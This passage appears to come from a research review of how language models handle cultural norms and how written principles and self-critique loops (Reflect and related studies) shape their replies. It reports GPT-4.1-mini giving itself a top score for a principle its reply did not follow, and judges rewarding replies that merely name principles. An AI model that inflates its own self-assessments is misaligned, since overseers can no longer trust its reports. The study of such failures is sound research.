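| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Stating a norm in the prompt helped more than naming the country, and doing both helped most. On the 3,495 scenarios that also had a value, adding the value to a prompt that named the country raised the score by 8 to 13 points. For example, Gemma suggested thermal baths, films and a long walk for a free weekend in Hungary, but put visiting family first when the prompt also stated the value. A general principle can therefore help a model choose among things it already associates with a country, which supports using guidelines like CultureCare's if the prompt also names the culture.

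### True norms that models doubt and false ones they repeat

When the prompt stated a true norm but no country, the models often rejected it. For example, people in Samoa usually point at things with their chin. When the prompt described this norm without naming the country, Gemma replied, "This is a trick question!" and explained that people point with their fingers. Gemma accepted the norm once the prompt mentioned Samoa. Qwen similarly called a Saudi gesture for "come here" incorrect until the prompt named Saudi Arabia.

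When a norm from outside the main English-speaking countries differed from the models' usual advice, the models followed it 61–67% of the time if the country wasn't named and 88–92% of the time if it was. A model may therefore correct users who describe their own custom without saying where they live.

But naming the country also made Llama and Gemma more likely to go along with false norms. They were 9 to 11 points less likely to give the right advice when a false norm came with a country than when it came alone. With only the country in the prompt, Llama described declining a second helping in Sweden as polite. When the prompt also claimed the opposite, Llama presented the false claim as Swedish etiquette.

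The researchers took questions that Llama had answered correctly when given only the country and added a false norm to the prompt. Llama then answered only 25.5% of them correctly. When the researchers blocked the model from reading the norm while it wrote its answer, accuracy rose to 88.9%, which shows that it hadn't lost the right answer. Even a model with good knowledge of a country can repeat a mistake in its prompt.

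How the prompt presented the false norm made a bigger difference than the country did. In this part of the study, Qwen gave the right advice 48% of the time when the prompt stated the norm plainly, 5% when it credited the norm to a guide to local customs, and 91% when the user added that they doubted it.

This is a serious risk for NormCraft, because the responder receives the generator's mistakes as background knowledge. The prompt warns that this knowledge may be wrong. The warning probably helps, much as the user's doubt did, but it might also make the responder ignore good norms. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the prompt without it.

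Training can make models more sceptical of the norms they are given. After training to correct false norms, all three models gave the right advice at least 85% of the time when the norm was false, but their scores fell by 5 to 7 points when it was true. They also became less likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario, as if that person's wish were another false claim about the country.

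### Patients who follow some norms and reject others

The tests so far treat one norm as right for everyone in a country. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) gives models invented patients who differ from one another within a culture. It includes ten patients each from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese culture, and each patient asks 52 health questions taken from real forums.

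The researchers assigned each patient's values at random, marking a value +1 if the patient holds it and −1 if not. The average of these numbers across the values behind a norm determines whether the patient follows it. In the Afghan profile, for example, hesitating to ask questions depends on respect for authority and politeness. A patient with both values follows the norm, and a patient with neither avoids it. A patient with only one averages zero, so the norm doesn't count towards the score.

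Another Afghan norm is fasting during Ramadan. A patient who fasts may need to take their tablets at different times, while one who doesn't may be annoyed by advice about fasting. The Follow rate is how often the reply accommodates norms the patient follows, and the Avoid rate is how often it respects their rejection of a norm. Each cell gives the Follow rate, then the Avoid rate, in percent.

| Information given | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 90B |
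|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health question only | 3.5 / 47.3 | 2.1 / 38.2 | 2.3 / 38.2 | 1.8 / 39.7 |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5 / 51.7 | 4.9 / 45.3 | 4.4 / 46.0 | 2.6 / 37.9 |
| Earlier conversations and step-by-step cultural reasoning | 10.3 / 52.5 | 10.5 / 46.9 | 5.1 / 46.4 | 3.8 / 39.0 |
| Patient's norms stated | 22.2 / 50.9 | 26.7 / 39.4 | 23.7 / 27.7 | 14.5 / 25.5 |

(A fifth model, Qwen-3.5-397B, often reasoned at length without producing an answer.)

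The earlier conversations never stated where a patient came from, but they contained clues, such as a greeting or a mention of halal food. The models made little use of these clues. Telling the models to look for cultural clues step by step helped somewhat, but stating the norms helped far more. A developer who knows which norms a patient observes should state them in the prompt rather than rely on the model to infer them.

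The Avoid rates start high because ordinary advice already suits someone who doesn't follow the norm. More worryingly, DeepSeek respected a patient's rejection of norms less often when the prompt spelled out which norms the patient avoided (28% of the time) than when it gave no information about them (38%). Llama's rate fell too. Perhaps mentioning a norm makes these models write about it even if the prompt says the patient rejects it, but Varadarajan and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

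The comparisons between settings are more reliable than the scores themselves. GPT-5.2 helped write the patients' conversations, wrote the marking checklists and scored the replies, including its own. Its judgments matched those of two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 74% of the time. A checklist could also be too strict. For example, one Chinese norm is to avoid appointments on dates with the numbers 4, 14 or 24, which a good reply about a rash might reasonably leave out. Neither this study nor NormCraft tested role-play.

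### When the person disagrees with the norm

In CCBench, the patient's own position is the correct answer. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) examines cases with no agreed answer, in which a local norm conflicts with someone's preference. For instance, people at a meal in Ethiopia share a dish, but a guest would be more comfortable with a separate portion. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

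Mistral 7B almost always chose the norm, even when the guest and the host both preferred to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed personal preferences most often. Models generally allowed preferences that involved identity, taste or health more often than those that involved only convenience.

Models also allowed more freedom in Western, English-speaking and Latin American countries than in most of Asia and the Middle East. They allowed the least when the person came from the country where the scene took place. These patterns suggest that a young woman in Lahore who dislikes a Pakistani custom but has to live with it would get less support from a model than an American visitor, who can go home.

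People who know a culture well see more room for disagreement. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do in such situations and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. A confident statement about what Indians expect may therefore convince people who have never lived in India the most.

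The models didn't reproduce this disagreement. Variation in a model's answers to a scenario correlated at most 0.24 with variation in people's answers. Role-play again had mixed results. When models were told to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender, the average error in predicting how many people would allow the preference fell from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen but rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek. The study didn't compare role-play with written guidelines.

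The forced choice is artificial, since a real guest could explain the problem or find a compromise. GPT-4o also wrote the preferences, so they may be milder or tidier than people's real ones. But the study matters for NormCraft because Zhang and colleagues built their training data from it. They used the statements about following the culture and left out the opposing preferences. The generator therefore learned what people in a place expect but had no training in recognising when someone has a good reason to do otherwise.

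Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that generated norms can make a country look uniform, reinforce stereotypes and turn a common practice into an obligation, and that some recognised practices perpetuate discrimination. They recommend presenting norms as expectations that apply only in certain contexts and letting users explain their circumstances, contest a norm or decline advice based on it. When a norm conflicts with a person's stated needs, they want the reply to respect the person's choices and protect against harm. The responder's prompts in their experiments contain no such instruction.

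The gay Lebanese man in CultureCare shows why Coverage alone is not enough. A responder given the local norm about homosexuality could avoid suggesting another confrontation that might put him at risk. But it could instead advise him to respect his family's expectations, and that reply would also get full marks for Coverage. CultureCare's marked signals are less likely to lead to such advice because they come from his own post.

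## Checking a reply against written principles: the Reflect experiments

Listing something in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. In CCBench, models told exactly which norms an invented patient followed accommodated those norms at most 27% of the time. The Reflect experiments test a possible remedy, in which the model compares its reply with each written principle and rewrites it if it falls short. They measure how well models follow principles in general. They didn't include cultural role-play or any assessment of whether the replies suited people from a particular culture.

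### Principles written by psychologists

In *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested written principles on cognitive reappraisal, a task that normally takes training in psychology. It means changing how someone interprets a situation so that they feel better about it. For example, a friend might remind a man who blames himself for a breakup that a relationship takes effort from both people.

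Psychologists wrote six sets of principles, each for one aspect of how people interpret events, such as whether they feel responsible or in control. Under the set on coping with problems, the model should help the person pick out what they can control, break it into manageable steps, and turn to friends or family if it feels overwhelming.

GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B then replied to Reddit posts about anxiety, anger, parenting and COVID-19. Four psychologists rated 184 of the replies. The table compares two prompts, a plain request to help the poster reappraise the situation and the same request with one set of principles added.

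| Average rating, plain → with principles | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the principles (1–10) | 3.88 → 7.31 | 6.25 → 7.81 | 4.36 → 6.50 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.31 → 3.81 | 3.88 → 3.75 | 2.86 → 3.43 |

The psychologists rated the replies against the same principles the models were given, so the first row mostly shows that the models followed those principles. Empathy is a more independent test, and it rose for two of the three models. The ratings cover only about eight replies per model and prompt, so Llama's small drop is hard to interpret.

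Models seem to need something specific to revise towards. When the researchers had the three models keep improving their replies without any principles, empathy fell for all of them, from 3.31 to 2.56 for GPT-4. When the models revised their replies with each of the six sets of principles in turn, empathy reached between 3.71 and 4.12.

Zhan and colleagues caution that their setting was mostly Western, with English-language posts and European and American psychologists. One set of principles encourages people to avoid individuals who upset them. When someone's distress involves their parents, a model could easily turn this into advice to cut ties with them, a problem the CultureCare researchers warn about.

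### Answer, score, criticise, revise

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, turned principle-guided revision into a general procedure that works with any list of principles and needs no training. One model does every step:

1. It answers the user with the full list of principles in its prompt.
2. It scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. If any score is below 3, it writes a critique of the answer, concentrating on the principles with low scores.
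4. It rewrites the answer to fix the faults in the critique.

For scores s₁ to sₙ on n principles, the model therefore revises only if

min(s₁, …, sₙ) < 3

Otherwise, the user gets the first answer. Constitutional AI used a similar cycle of criticism and revision, but only to produce training data, whereas Reflect runs it while the user waits.

The researchers wrote one list of 12 principles and another of 10, deliberately choosing principles the models were unlikely to have learned in training. Several mention culture. One requires at least two cultural perspectives in any discussion of ethics, and another discourages prescribing a single cultural norm where practices differ. Others call for postcolonial critiques, a historical parallel from outside the West, or the Japanese idea of *ma*, leaving room for silence and what goes unsaid. The 10-principle list also includes an instruction to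 work major events from US history into replies.

These principles are a good test of whether a model follows instructions, but they don't measure cultural sensitivity well, because a postcolonial critique would satisfy the first list even if the person asking had no use for it.

GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral 7B each answered 500 prompts per list. The prompts came from collections designed to provoke bad behaviour. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, scored every reply on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

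| Violations, principles listed → full loop | 12 principles | 10 principles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% → 3.5% | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% → 13.3% | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% → 2.9% | 13.8% → 7.7% |

Listing the principles in the prompt accounted for most of GPT-4.1-mini's improvement. Its average score on the 12 principles was 1.68 with no principles in the prompt, 4.55 with the list, and 4.65 with the full loop. The loop mainly caught occasional bad failures. Claude Haiku was the exception, violating almost half of the principles listed in its prompt.

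Newer models may benefit less from the loop. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the loop raised the average score by 0.51 for the smallest model and by only 0.07 for the largest, which already scored 4.85 with the list alone.

The scores come from a model judge. Fifty people recruited online agreed with it on whether a reply violated a principle 89% of the time for one list of principles and 81% for the other, about as often as they agreed with each other. Bell and colleagues suspect that the judge favours replies that mention each principle explicitly.

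#### What the loop costs

Scoring a reply takes one extra call to the model, and criticizing and revising it takes one more. With the 12 unusual principles, GPT-4.1-mini used about 3,700 tokens per reply, five times as many as with the list of principles alone. With three familiar principles (honest, helpful and harmless), the multiple was 3.7, because fewer answers needed revision.

A more thorough method that could revise an answer several times cut violations of the 12 principles to 1.4%, compared with 3.5% for Reflect. However, it used 28 times as many tokens as the list alone, and on the three familiar principles it raised the violation rate from 0.27% to 0.53%. Rewriting a good answer can evidently make it worse, so it makes sense to revise only after a low score.

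The loop barely affected factual reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini solved 95% of a set of school maths problems with or without it. On 500 multiple-choice questions from many subjects, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.8% with the loop, but it fell just as much when the prompt only listed the principles.

#### Obedient replies that got worse

Two of the examples Bell and colleagues print show why following the principles is a limited goal. In one, a parent wants to motivate a child to do chores. Mistral first recommended a chart and a reward system, and rated that answer 1 for US history. Its revised answer follows the principles better but is worse advice. It suggests teaching the child about responsibility through the Great Depression or the Underground Railroad, the network that helped people escape slavery.

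Mistral also flagged that its first answer ignored cultural differences, but gave it a 3 on that principle. A 3 doesn't trigger revision, so the final answer still doesn't describe how families elsewhere divide housework, though it has more American history.

The other example is a request for ways to hurt people through online trolling. In a long reply, GPT-4.1-mini refused, recommended kindness, and praised silence, describing "the Japanese 'ma' principle" as a good way to calm a conflict. It then gave itself a 5 for *ma*, even though the reply left no room for silence.

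### Training a model to check its own replies

A model that is only prompted to follow the loop is limited by how well it already reasons about principles. The Duke University group behind Reflect has since published a way to train that skill. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to write a draft, assess it, decide whether to keep or revise it, and produce a final reply, all in one response.

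In training, the models first learned the format from worked examples, most of which GPT-4.1 had written. Then they wrote their own responses and earned rewards when a judge preferred their revision to their draft. They also earned rewards for drafts that beat the untrained model's answer, which removed the incentive to write a bad draft and then fix it. Each prompt came with a different selection from 125 principles, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising one list.

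The researchers then tested the trained models on 16 principles left out of training, comparing them with untrained versions that used either system prompting or prompted reflection. System prompting only lists the principles in the prompt, while prompted reflection also takes the model through a version of the Reflect loop. The trained models won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons against system prompting and 66.8–86.9% against prompted reflection, with ties counted as half a win.

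None of the 16 principles is about cultural difference. The closest are two that forbid discrimination. Another, asking for clarification when a question is unclear, would suit a prompt based on cultural humility, but the win rates cover all the principles together, so they don't show its separate effect. The training principles included accepting people of every race and religion and sharing underrepresented history. All the work was in English, and the human raters were in the United States.

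#### How the researchers judged the wins

Claude Opus 4.8 read the principles, the user's message and two replies, and decided which reply followed the principles better. As a check on its verdicts, 162 people made some of the same comparisons. On the 16 new principles, Claude agreed with the human majority in 97% of comparisons between the trained model and system prompting, but in only 61% of those between the trained model and prompted reflection. The majority still preferred the trained model's replies to those from prompted reflection, with a win rate of 77%, but that figure comes from just 28 comparisons.

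The trained models beat prompted reflection partly because they revised more often. They revised 97% of their drafts on average, compared with 57% for prompted reflection. When both revised, the trained models' win rates ranged from a near-even 55% for the smaller Olmo model to 83% for Tulu.

Length is another possible explanation, because a longer reply has more room to satisfy a list of principles. The trained models' final replies were about twice as long as those from prompted reflection. Mistral and Tulu still won about three-quarters of comparisons when their reply was no longer than the other one, but the smaller Olmo model won only 45%. The two largest models wrote too few replies this short to test. Someone in distress may also not want to read a longer reply.

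The training carried over fairly well to professional principles for medicine and finance, with win rates of 52–91% against system prompting. The results for legal principles were erratic. Qwen won 49% of comparisons when the prompt listed all 53 legal principles and 16% when it listed 12. Bell and colleagues left the legal results out of their main findings because they doubted the judge's reliability in that domain.

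The trained models are simpler to use than prompted reflection because the developer only has to supply the principles. They used about 2,150 tokens per prompt, compared with 3,490 for prompted reflection and 960 for system prompting. But they generated more text than prompted reflection did, and generated text usually costs more than text the model reads.

### A CultureCare guideline in the loop

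None of these studies used the CultureCare guidelines. The example below, whose replies and score are invented, shows how the loop might apply guideline 6, "See the problem within the writer's cultural context", to the case of the 20-year-old with depression and strict parents.

1. Answer: "Eight years is a long time to feel this low. You're an adult, so your parents don't get to decide who you are. Tell them to back off, and if they won't, stop talking to them for a while."
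2. Score: 2 out of 5.
3. Critique: The answer treats the pressure as something he can end by refusing it. He grew up with these expectations and may share some of them. Cutting contact could also cost him support while he is depressed.
4. Revision: "Eight years is a long time to feel this low, especially when you're expected to be above the rest. You can get help for the depression before you settle anything with your parents. Is there a relative they respect who might understand?"

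The revision is better, but it depends entirely on the low score in step 2. A model that doesn't detect a problem with telling him to stop talking to his parents might give its answer a 4, and he would receive it unchanged. Bell and colleagues argue that models are better at recognising violations than at avoiding them. That may be less true of cultural errors, since every model judge in the JuICE experiment missed more than half of those that native speakers marked. An in-culture evaluator could score the answers during development, when replies don't have to be instant.

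### Vague principles are harder to check

If the model scored the same two replies on guideline 2, "Be comfortable with differences", both might get a 4 because neither expresses discomfort. Comfort is an attitude, and the guideline doesn't specify what it looks like in a reply to a stranger. A model might raise its score by adding "I fully respect your culture", much as GPT-4.1-mini got its 5 by naming *ma*.

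A more concrete version gives the model something to look for in the text. The rewordings below are suggestions, and nobody has tested them.

| Guideline | Version that is easier to check | Problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Be comfortable with differences | Don't call a family's customs strange or backward | A polite reply that assumes everyone should move out at 18 |
| Demonstrate knowledge of the writer's culture | Make no claim about the culture that the post doesn't support | A reply that leaves out something useful |
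| See the problem within the writer's cultural context | Before suggesting a step that involves the family, consider how they might react | A reply that overestimates how strict they are |

Some evidence suggests that specific criteria make checking more reliable. In *SPRI*, Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had models score 2,780 replies to tasks such as planning and reasoning, then compared the scores with human ratings. With a general list of qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.42. The correlation was 0.47 with criteria that a model had written for each task and 0.55 with criteria that people had written for each task. The other three models also did best with the human-written criteria. None of the tasks was about culture.

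A concrete principle can still be a bad one. Mistral could easily check whether its advice on chores mentioned US history, but doing so made the advice worse. Even a sensible principle, such as "Don't call a family's customs strange or backward", could make a model less likely to tell someone plainly that a violent custom is wrong.

One way around this is to keep the general principle and have a model work out what it means for each message. Zhan and colleagues tried this on 30 of the Reddit posts from the reappraisal study. A model wrote principles for each post, using one of the psychologists' sets as an example, and a second model criticised them until they seemed good enough. GPT-4 then rated from 1 to 10 how well the replies followed the psychologists' principles. Across four models, the replies averaged 7.6 with a plain prompt, 8.0 with principles written for the post, and 8.4 with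 the psychologists' own. For three of the four models, replies scored higher on empathy with the principles written for the post than with the psychologists'.

In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini's score dropped from 7.9 with the plain prompt to 2.1 when the researchers gave it a single principle that had nothing to do with reappraisal. CultureCare's guideline about the sociopolitical system is unlikely to do that much damage to a reply about a parents' divorce, but a model that had to score its reply on that guideline might well add politics to raise the score. A developer could prevent this by letting the model mark a guideline as not applicable, which Reflect's 1-to-5 scale doesn't allow.
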